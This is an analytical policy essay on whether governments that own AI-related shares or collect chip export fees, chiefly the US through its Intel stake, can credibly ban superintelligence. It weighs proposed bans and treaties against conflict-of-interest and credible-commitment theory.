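# Can governments that invest in AI and promote it credibly ban superintelligence?

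## What a superintelligence ban would ask of governments

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build it, and since 2025 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to ban its development. Many of the governments that would have to write and enforce a ban have also invested money or political capital in the AI industry. They hold shares in chipmakers, collect fees on chip exports, invest through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and build national strategies on AI growth. Critics call this a conflict of interest and argue that such governments cannot credibly prohibit superintelligence.

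The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released the best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it.

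The word "superintelligence" also has a looser use. The News International, in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026), reported that President Trump had announced at the United Nations that he would rename AI "superintelligence". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. A government can therefore sign a document about superintelligence without moving towards a ban.

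### What the proposals contain

The most prominent American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

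The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which covers any system trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and developers would then need a charter from that department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). ABC News gave the bill long odds in the current Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Democrats take over both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and will still be able to veto the bill.

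In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The campaign group ControlAI drew it up. In ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the prohibition "binds the Crown", so it would apply to the state as well as to companies. The draft also makes automating AI research a separate offence, with penalties of up to life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Suppliers of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, would have to keep registers of who uses how much of it and for what.

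National laws alone would not stop companies in other countries from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Campaigners therefore want a treaty, an idea that predates the current bills. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an agreement among the United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set limits on computation, which would have legal force in each member state. The agency could lower the limits if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

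Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence, have written the most detailed version. Their draft would have a coalition led by the United States and China do the following:

- prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
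- locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility;
- restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

People could keep using existing AI models. The halt on new ones might last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

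Campaigners think inspectors could verify a ban because so few companies control the supply of the most advanced AI chips. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, stresses that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of these chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that make them, and Nvidia in the United States dominates their design. A treaty would work by restricting supply at these few companies. Governments that have taken a financial interest in AI have often taken it in chips, so the same state could face a conflict of interest, counting and restricting the goods that bring it income.

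### Regulation, pacing and prohibition

Governments already have milder options than a ban, and the difference in what each would cost the industry is central to the dispute.

Ordinary regulation governs how companies build, test or sell AI and leaves the products legal. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill, is a light example that would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, as Common Dreams reported. The stricter Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (*S. 2938*) would make companies put advanced systems through a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's summary. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which a large AI company could pay while continuing the violation.

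Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without forbidding it. Its leading advocate, Amodei, runs one of the companies that develop the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and added that progress would "still seem fast". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that build better AI systems, but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A temporary pause goes further than pacing, as in the bill that Sanders introduced in March to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026).

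A prohibition sets no date for development to resume. Sanders and Casar want theirs to be permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow the ban to end only once certain conditions are met, and nobody can set a date for meeting them.

In a hypothetical example, a government owns 10% of a company that investors value at $1,000 billion. Half of that value comes from present products and their ordinary successors, and half from superintelligent products expected later, net of the cost of building them. A safety rule would reduce the whole company's value by 2%, while a pause would delay the superintelligent products by three years and change nothing else. If investors discount future income at 10% a year, the delay would reduce the value of the superintelligent half from $500 billion to 500 ÷ 1.1³, or about $376 billion.

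| Rule | Value of the company | Value of the state's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 billion | $100 billion |
| Safety rule | $980 billion | $98 billion |
| Three-year pause | $876 billion | $87.6 billion |
| Ban on superintelligence | $500 billion | $50 billion |

The safety rule costs the government $2 billion as a shareholder, and the ban costs it $50 billion. A state's record of passing safety rules for an industry it partly owns is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a ban.

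Nobody knows how much of any lab's value comes from present products and how much from future ones, though there are signs that investors are paying for the future ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion before its stock market listing, when it had managed two consecutive profitable quarters. Such a figure counts all the revenue a company might conceivably compete for, and much of that revenue may not require superintelligence.

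The table also makes the ban look better by leaving out any loss of current products. Two critics argue that a ban would affect those too. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that no clear test separates superintelligent systems from current ones, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take today's frontier models off the market. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the American bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research, which the bill's sponsors have said today's models already have.

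Kaplan's point is too strong as a general claim. Legislators can use a proxy such as training compute, and the treaty draft does so while leaving existing models in use. But such a proxy can also cover models well short of superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the draft would allow for new training. The definition in the sponsors' summary is also broad, since it includes systems that only match humans across a wide range of tasks. Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI released a model on the day Sanders announced the legislation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI at about human level.

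How much a ban would cost a government depends heavily on how the law is written. If the rule also halved the value of the hypothetical company's current business, the state's holding would fall to $25 billion. The cost could also rise after the law took effect, because each improvement in algorithms would give regulators a reason to lower the compute limit. Casar has suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, which might cost less, but Reason notes that the current text does not define self-improvement.

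### The roles a state can play

A state can relate to the AI industry in five ways, and the United States does all of them.

The US federal government is a part-owner of the industry, having agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It also collects fees and taxes, and in the same month it struck a deal with Nvidia and its rival AMD for 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. It promotes the industry, meaning that it has an official duty or has made a political promise to help it grow. Out-Law News described the Sanders bill as unlikely to advance because it conflicts with the Trump administration's pro-AI agenda. The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

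A government with large interests in AI can still restrict a leading lab's products. Miotti recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both. But that order addressed a security worry about two specific models, and a superintelligence ban would require governments to give up much more, a whole class of future AI.

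These roles can conflict even within one politician's programme. Three months before the ban bill, Sanders introduced legislation for a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

### Cash-flow rights and control rights

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company, through shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares. It can carry cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the company's profits or value, and control rights, which are the power to decide or veto what the company does.

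Ordinary shares carry both a financial stake and voting rights. A state that owns 10% of the hypothetical company receives 10% of any dividend and casts 10% of the votes. It would lose $50 billion if a ban were imposed, yet the other shareholders can outvote it on everything.

Lawyers can separate control of a company from the claim on its profits. The state could instead hold a golden share, a special share that confers vetoes and often no claim on profit. It could then block, say, the training of a model above a certain size, and without a claim on profit it would lose nothing as a shareholder. Alternatively, its 10% holding could carry 51% of the votes. The state could then order the company to abandon superintelligence, subject to any duties company law imposes towards the other owners. If that caused a $500 billion loss, the state would bear $50 billion of it and the other owners $450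 billion.

Taxes and fees give a government income from a company without control over it, and this income can exceed what the government would receive from owning shares. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the Treasury takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 10% shareholder has a claim on 7.9 of the remaining 79 cents.

The money in these arrangements gives a state a reason to avoid a ban, and the control gives it a way to stop a particular company. A state needs neither to legislate, since it can outlaw a product without owning any shares. But a ban needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to believe the state will keep even when doing so becomes expensive. The promise might have to last for decades while the forgone income grows, and others would have to decide whether to trust a state that owns, taxes, promotes and buys AI to keep it.

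## What counts as a government's conflict of interest

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote the usual definition of a conflict of interest, for medicine, in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A conflict exists when a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes the definition and applies it to companies that pay for academic research and might come to set its agenda.

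A conflict of interest depends on a person's situation, not her conduct. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict whenever she considers prescribing its drug, even if she always prescribes correctly. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* explains that outsiders can rarely establish a decision-maker's motives, and that people competent to judge the decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. This is a particular worry with superintelligence, since a government that misjudged the danger might discover its mistake too late for a ban to help. Sincere officials can also have conflicts. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* describes the work of Archon Fung and Thompson, who point out that officials may deceive themselves about their motives.

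### From persons to states

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), an institution has a conflict of interest when its finances, or those of its senior officials, threaten to influence decisions about its main purpose. For example, a university has a conflict if it tests a drug made by a biotechnology company in which it owns shares.

Institutional conflicts of interest can be harder to handle than personal ones. A dean with nothing to gain can review a decision when one professor has a conflict, but if the university itself has the conflict, the dean's own reputation may depend on the university's finances. The Institute of Medicine therefore wanted the university's governing board to take charge of such conflicts. A national government has no board above it. Legislatures, courts and voters can check ministers, but legislators and voters also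 have an interest in the public money at stake.

A government considering a ban on superintelligence has a primary interest in protecting the public from the dangers the ban would address. Its secondary interest is whatever it stands to gain from AI's growth, such as income, a rise in the value of its shares, or the chance to keep a political promise. The government has a conflict of interest if these gains tend to distort its judgment about whether to ban superintelligence and how strictly. By the Institute of Medicine's criteria, a conflict is more serious when the secondary interest is large, when the decision-maker has wide discretion, and when a bad decision could do great harm. A decision about superintelligence involves wide discretion and possibly enormous harm, whatever the size of the government's stake.

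### Is public revenue a secondary interest at all?

An obvious objection is that a government's income belongs to the public. Dividends from a chipmaker can pay for hospitals, and a minister who worries about losing them is doing their job. The National Academies use a separate term, "conflict of obligation," for a choice between two duties that each have a claim to priority, such as keeping a patient's confidence and protecting someone the patient might infect. Peters argues in *Conflict of interest as a cross-cutting problem of governance* that reconciling rival interests is ordinary work for any regulator, and that if every such case counted as a conflict of interest, hardly any decision would be free of one.

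Peters nonetheless holds that a genuine public interest can be an improper basis for a particular decision. In Zurich, police who feared hooliganism stopped shopkeepers from selling takeaway alcohol during a football match. A court ruled the order illegal because public order, though a legitimate concern, had too little to do with the purpose of the restaurant law the police were applying. Similarly, European Union law allows member states to restrict gambling to prevent fraud or protect consumers, but not to raise money.

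Whether a government should consider its income from AI also depends on the decision. A parliament considering a ban should weigh the economic cost, which includes lost revenue. But the state's expected dividends are irrelevant when an agency is judging whether scientists now consider superintelligence safe enough to lift a ban.

Even in parliament, the state's own holding deserves little extra weight. In the earlier example, a ban costs the company's owners $500 billion in total whether the state holds 10% of the shares or none. The holding changes who bears the loss but not its size, so a legislator who counted the whole loss would reach the same verdict either way. A legislator who opposed the ban only because the state owned shares would be under the kind of influence Thompson called undue.

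The objection is partly right. Foreigners may own many of the other shares, and their losses may matter less to a national parliament. A lost dollar of public revenue may also do more harm than a lost dollar of private wealth, because the government must make up for it by taxing, borrowing or cutting services.

### Lobbying, capture and private holdings

Lobbying is an attempt by outsiders to persuade officials. A government can have a conflict of interest without being lobbied, because it has its own reasons to want the industry to grow. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A conflict of interest can lead to capture, but so can other things, such as relying on the industry for technical advice.

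Critics of state shareholding raise different problems. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer called the proposed 5% stake "a recipe for cronyism and regulatory capture". He expected companies to spend their time courting officials instead of customers. With a conflict of interest, officials might protect the company's value even if no one courted them.

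Officials may also hold private investments in AI, which would create a conflict even if the state had none. Personal and state conflicts can overlap. *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* draws on interviews in Bangladesh, where senior officials sat on the board of British American Tobacco's local company. Interviewees worried that these officials owed duties to shareholders as well as to the public, and one noted that they also received directors' fees.

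The most prominent private holdings in AI are President Trump's. An account in his name made 3,642 trades, worth between $220 million and $750 million, in the first three months of 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *How Trump's 'unusual' brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions*). On 10 February, the account bought shares in Nvidia and other chip companies, and sold between $5 million and $25 million each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A letter to Trump that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August focuses on the timing of the trades. The account bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares and up to $100,000 of AMD shares on 6 January, a week before the administration made it easier for both companies to sell AI chips to China.

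These dates do not prove that inside knowledge guided the trades. An account that trades about 50 times a day will sometimes buy shares just before good news by chance, and the letter picks out purchases of that kind.

The White House replied that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest". The Trump Organization, his family company, said that outside financial institutions made every investment decision. NOTUS's *What Donald Trump Knows About His Stock Investments* (2026) pointed out that the two statements seemed to contradict each other. Trump's son Eric called the arrangement a blind trust, but the president had signed a disclosure listing the trades. Trump could legally own and trade the shares because the presidency is mostly exempt from federal conflict-of-interest law, but he paid a $200 fine for reporting trades late. The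 replies concern who chose the investments, but under Thompson's definition Trump has a conflict regardless, because he can affect the value of shares he knows he owns.

Foreign money can create a private conflict too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family co-founded. The parties signed the deal days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Tahnoon also chairs the Emirati AI company G42, and in May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the Emirates import large numbers of advanced AI chips. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. A president whose family receives such a sum has a secondary interest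 in the buyer's goodwill, although the order of events does not show that the payment led to the chip agreement.

A president's private conflict of interest can end when he sells his investments or leaves office, but the state's interest would remain. Intel is an example of both. Trump's account accumulated Intel shares in early 2026, when the government already owned part of the company, and on 30 April he posted that "Intel stock continues to rise". The dispute over superintelligence is mainly about the state's interest, which ethics rules for individual officials would not remove.

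### Hard cases

Eric Trump also argued that anyone who buys a broad index fund owns a little Nvidia. A state that holds such a fund has a weaker conflict than one that holds Nvidia alone. Some of the money and engineers freed by a ban would go to other companies in the fund, and the fund would lose value if superintelligence wrecked the economy. How much weaker the conflict is depends largely on AI's share of the market. If AI companies make up 30% of the fund and a ban halves their value, the fund loses 15%, and its other companies would have to rise by about 21% to make up for it. Roytburg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment is driving roughly 40% of this year's earnings growth in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

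A golden share that gives the state a veto but no claim on profit does not by itself create a conflict of interest, because it gives the state no direct financial reason to oppose a ban. The way a government uses the share could create one. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, argues that the US government should hold golden shares in the leading AI companies so that it can regulate them, but he notes that a government could use such a share to force a company to pay a dividend. Officials who direct a company may also come to see its success as their own.

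A ministry that owns no stake in AI but is accountable for AI growth has a conflict of interest if it also has a say in the ban. The National Academies count professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests. Conflict rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, not because it necessarily corrupts more. Peters would describe the ministry as wearing two hats, like a professor who must grade students impartially and also write their job references. A ministry with no part in the decision is only an advocate, and the officials who do decide can discount its advice.

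Corporate tax is the most awkward case, because almost every government collects it. Desai, Dyck and Zingales (2005), in *Theft and Taxes*, call the state "de facto the largest minority shareholder" in almost all corporations. The 21% US corporate tax is something like a non-voting 21% share. The Treasury also bears part of a company's losses, since the company can deduct them from later taxable profits. The resemblance is close enough that Baker (2017) proposed replacing the tax with non-voting shares given to the government. The Washington Post's *How Trump's Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem* (2025) suggested putting such shares in a sovereign wealth fund.

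If investors value the hypothetical company at $1,000 billion after tax, its pre-tax profits are worth about $1,266 billion (1,000 ÷ 0.79), and the Treasury's tax claim is worth $266 billion. A ban that halved those profits would cost the Treasury $133 billion in tax and $50 billion on a 10% shareholding. Selling all the shares would therefore remove only $50 billion of the $183 billion exposure.

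That sum leaves out the tax that other companies would pay if they hired the engineers and attracted the investment. If they replaced more than about 62% of the lost taxable profit, the Treasury would lose less in tax than on its shares. The shares would fall on the day investors began to expect a ban, and anyone could calculate the government's loss. The lost tax would be spread over many years, and officials would find it hard to separate from other changes in revenue. A lab also pays no corporate tax while it makes no profit.

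Taxation gives a state an interest in AI profits, as it does in the profits of any industry. If that alone were a disqualifying conflict, no government could credibly ban anything that made money. A government's interest is more concentrated when it also owns shares in particular AI companies, collects fees on particular chips or has promised growth from AI. Critics need to show that this additional interest makes a ban less credible.

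### Passing a ban and keeping it

A critic who says a government cannot credibly ban superintelligence may mean that the government is unwilling to enact a ban, or that nobody would believe its promise to keep one. A parliament could pass a ban by a large majority and still fail to convince other countries that the next parliament would keep it.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why such promises are hard to keep. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so its best policy is to refuse to pay for flood defences there. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and the government pays for the dams. The government does what seems best at each moment, yet the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

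A superintelligence ban could fail in a similar way. If AI companies expected repeal, they would keep their research teams together and their chips ready, which would make repeal quicker and more profitable. Suppose lifting the ban in its first year would add $500 billion to the hypothetical company's value, and better chips and algorithms raise this amount by 10% a year. A government that owned 10% of the company would gain $50 billion by lifting the ban at once and about $130 billion by lifting it after ten years.

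Share prices would give some idea of whether investors believed the promise. If the company were worth $500 billion under a permanent ban and $1,000 billion without one, a market value of $600 billion would imply that investors saw roughly a one-in-five chance of early repeal.

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast described a way to make a government's promises more believable. England's Stuart kings sometimes failed to repay their loans on time, and lenders were wary of them. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change its financial obligations without the consent of Parliament, which represented many of the people with money to lend. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates later fell. Other economic historians doubt that lenders came to trust the government so quickly. Nathan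 Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that borrowing costs stayed high for decades.

North and Weingast argue that lenders could trust the Crown once the people who would lose from a broken promise had the power to stop the Crown from breaking it. A state that owns AI shares is less able to make a credible promise, because it would profit from breaking its own ban. But a government that lost $50 billion by passing a ban would show more resolve than one with nothing to lose. It could strengthen the promise by then selling its shares at the reduced price.

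### The argument in four premises

The case against governments with interests in AI depends on four premises:

1. The leading AI states have material stakes in the industry.
2. Such stakes make governments more lenient towards it.
3. The effect is strong enough to block a ban that would otherwise pass.
4. No institutional arrangement removes the effect.

Accounts and budgets can show how large a government's financial interest is. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concluded that such a holding would give the US government a financial incentive to help the company grow. The sum is less than 1% of annual federal spending. A small stake can still matter, and the National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions. But that research concerns individuals,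 and a finance ministry may not respond to a small dividend the way a doctor responds to a gift.

Leniency is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the conflict of interest changed how the government regulated. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* describes a state as both shareholder and referee when it owns shares in a company it regulates. That identifies an incentive to be lenient, but doesn't show that the incentive had an effect. Better evidence would come from comparing how a government treated an industry before and after it bought a stake, or how it treated a company it partly owned and a rival in which it had no stake.

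Even these comparisons can mislead, because governments often invest in industries they already favour. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's dependence on the oil companies in its wealth fund has held back its climate policy, but a country that produces so much oil might have been slow to act on climate without the fund too. Ownership could also make a government stricter. Avi-Yonah warns that voters may blame a government that owns part of the AI industry for failing to stop harm from AI, and fear of that blame would give politicians a reason to act early.

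Even if a state's stake in AI is proven to affect policy, it might not determine whether a ban passes. Suppose the stake takes five votes away from a bill that needs 51. That would defeat a bill that otherwise had 53 votes, but one with 30 would fail anyway. Testing the third premise therefore requires estimating whether a ban would pass without the stake, given other obstacles such as rivalry with China, company lobbying and sincere doubts about the danger. Past bans on profitable products can help with that estimate, especially where only some governments had a stake in the product.

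The claim that no arrangement removes the effect is the broadest of the four, and one arrangement that reliably worked would refute it. Tech Policy Press' *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end?* argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority "without clear institutional firewalls", which implies that firewalls might work. The most useful evidence would come from countries that separated the owner from the regulator and then faced a decision that would seriously harm the owner's interests.

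All four premises concern whether a government would pass a ban. Critics need to prove less if they claim only that other countries would not trust that government to keep one. The National Academies list public confidence as one of the two purposes of conflict-of-interest rules, because reasonable suspicion can destroy trust even when every decision is sound. China might prepare to resume its own research if it thought American repeal likely enough, even without proof that American shareholdings had distorted American policy. The United States could reason the same way about China.

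## The US government's shares and export fees

The critics' first premise is that the leading AI states have material stakes in the industry. This is easiest to check for the United States. The US government owns shares, most importantly in the chipmaker Intel, and has charged Nvidia for permission to sell chips to China. Officials have also discussed buying stakes in frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, but have not announced any purchase.

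### The Intel deal

Intel is the only US-headquartered company that can manufacture advanced chips, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. By August 2025 Intel had won billions of dollars in federal grants, mostly under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. The government had not yet paid $8.9 billion of this money.

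That month President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on 11 August, and the Commerce Department then demanded about 10% of the company in return for the unpaid grants. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan 2026) describes Intel's internal notes on the talks, which came out in a shareholder's lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to mistake the demand for a negotiation. The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the terms were not attractive to the company, but two days later the directors approved the deal.

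The shareholder, Richard Paisner, alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

The Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total. Trump announced that the United States had paid nothing for them, which was true in the sense that the government had already promised Intel the money. Klaassen (2026) notes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the 9.9% stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

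The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal power. It has no seat on the board and no special right to company information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). It received about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed. A third party holds the rest in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme.

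The new deal also cancelled two rights the government had under an earlier CHIPS Act grant of $2.2 billion, which were to take money back if Intel broke the grant's conditions and to share in profits. Officials therefore have one less reason to check what Intel does with public money, and the government's shares give them a reason to want a higher share price.

Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that the government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. The November value was 2.75 times their cost. Trump said in early July that he thought the government had made "60 or $70 billion".

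If a superintelligence ban halved Intel's share price, the government would lose about $12 billion on paper, roughly a third of what it lost between June and November. The effect of a ban is hard to predict. Phillips attributes much of the share price's rise and fall to hopes about AI, but Intel also makes ordinary processors for personal computers and servers, which customers would keep buying.

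### The rest of the portfolio

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, keeps the most complete public list of the government's investments, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. In July 2026, the list included 30 deals since January 2025 that involve direct ownership, with a total value of $26.7 billion. Intel accounts for a third of that total. By November, according to Klaassen, the government had stakes in 40 companies.

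Most of the deals have little to do with AI. Nine of the first 16 analysed in CFR's *How the Government Invests* were with mining and processing companies. The Defense Department, for instance, became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States, and promised to buy all of the company's magnets for ten years at a guaranteed minimum price. The government also holds a golden share in U.S. Steel.

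A few deals are closer to AI. The government has a stake in xLight, a company working on the extreme ultraviolet light used to print advanced chips. It also has an option on a fifth of Westinghouse, the nuclear reactor builder. CSIS links the push for nuclear power to AI's electricity demand, so a ban that slowed data centre construction could make that option less valuable. The Commerce Department announced nine deals with quantum computing companies in one week, but quantum computing is a separate technology. Roytburg describes those deals as closer to preliminary terms than to signed contracts.

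The $26.7 billion total therefore overstates the US government's financial interest in AI. Nearly all of what a ban would cost the government as a shareholder would come from its stake in Intel.

The holdings also differ in whether they bring the government money, control or both:

| Holding | Link to AI | Cash-flow rights | Control rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 9.9% | Makes chips for data centres | Yes | Votes, mostly pledged to the board |
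| xLight | Chipmaking equipment | Yes | Not in any public securities filing |
| Westinghouse | Power for data centres | Option to buy 20% at a discount | Can force a stock market listing if the company's value passes $30 billion |
| Quantum computing companies | Separate technology | Yes, if the deals are completed | Not settled |
| MP Materials, 15% | Little | Yes | Votes, as largest shareholder |
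| U.S. Steel golden share | None | None | Veto over major decisions |
| Charge on Nvidia's H200 sales to China | AI chips | 25% tariff | None over the company |

The government has a large financial interest in Intel but few formal powers over it. The stake gives it a reason to hesitate over a ban but would barely help it enforce one. The U.S. Steel share shows that the government can obtain a veto without a claim on profit, but it has not done this for AI chips.

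### Law, records and oversight

Roytburg finds that only one of the agencies involved, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority from Congress to own shares. Congress created it in 2018 to invest in developing countries, and it made six of the 30 deals. The Commerce Department has based more than a dozen chip and quantum deals on the CHIPS Act, which does not expressly allow the government to become a shareholder, as Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute points out (Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*). A defence bill now before Congress would give the Pentagon explicit permission, which Lincicome takes as a sign that it lacked permission before.

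CFR's *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* argues that some agencies have found strong legal grounds for demanding ownership in return for aid, though it accepts that lawsuits such as the one over Intel may limit others. If the courts undid the Intel deal, the government would lose its main AI shareholding without having decided to sell it.

No agency keeps a single record of all the government's stakes in companies. At least four agencies hold stakes, each under its own rules, and private companies such as xLight file nothing with the securities regulator. A member of Congress who wanted to know what the government could lose from a ban on superintelligence would have to ask each agency or rely on a think tank.

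Federal budget rules also hide the gains. When an agency makes a loan, it charges its annual budget only for the expected loss, so it charges $10 million for a $100 million loan on which it expects to lose $10 million. When it buys $100 million of shares, it must charge the full $100 million, as it would for ordinary spending. The rules provide almost no way to record the shares' later value. No budget document showed the government's Intel stake rising from $8.9 billion to the $42 billion that Roytburg reported in July, and none would show the later fall.

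This complicates the critics' argument. Commerce Department officials cannot spend a paper gain on Intel shares, and a fall in the share price does not reduce the department's budget. Any pressure the stake puts on the government is probably political, since a president who has boasted about a profit would not want to explain losing it.

CFR's proposed rule change could strengthen the conflict of interest. An agency would at first charge 85% of the price of new shares to its budget. The charge could later fall to 65% if the agency's earlier investments had kept most of their value. CFR set a floor so that managers would not chase profits, but they would still have a reason to fear losses. A ban that reduced the value of the agency's existing shares could raise the budget charge for its next purchases.

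Congress supervised government shareholding much more closely after the 2008 financial crisis than it does today. The Troubled Asset Relief Program, a $700 billion fund for rescuing banks and other companies, had its own inspector general, who reported to Congress every quarter. A congressional panel also oversaw the program, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audited it regularly. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that the public was not being told how the companies used the money. Roytburg found no comparable arrangement for today's portfolio.

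In the rescue, the government also bought shares to get companies through an emergency, so it had a natural point to sell them. Klaassen describes the new stakes as bids for control "without an exit strategy". If the government holds these shares indefinitely, it could have a financial interest in the industry for as long as a ban would need to last.

### Charging for chip exports

Washington's second financial interest in AI began with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The deal giving the government 15% of the revenue followed in August (Al Jazeera, *Trump clears way for sale of powerful Nvidia H200 chips to China*, 2025). Nvidia reported only about $60 million of H20 sales under the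 licences, which would make the government's share about $9 million.

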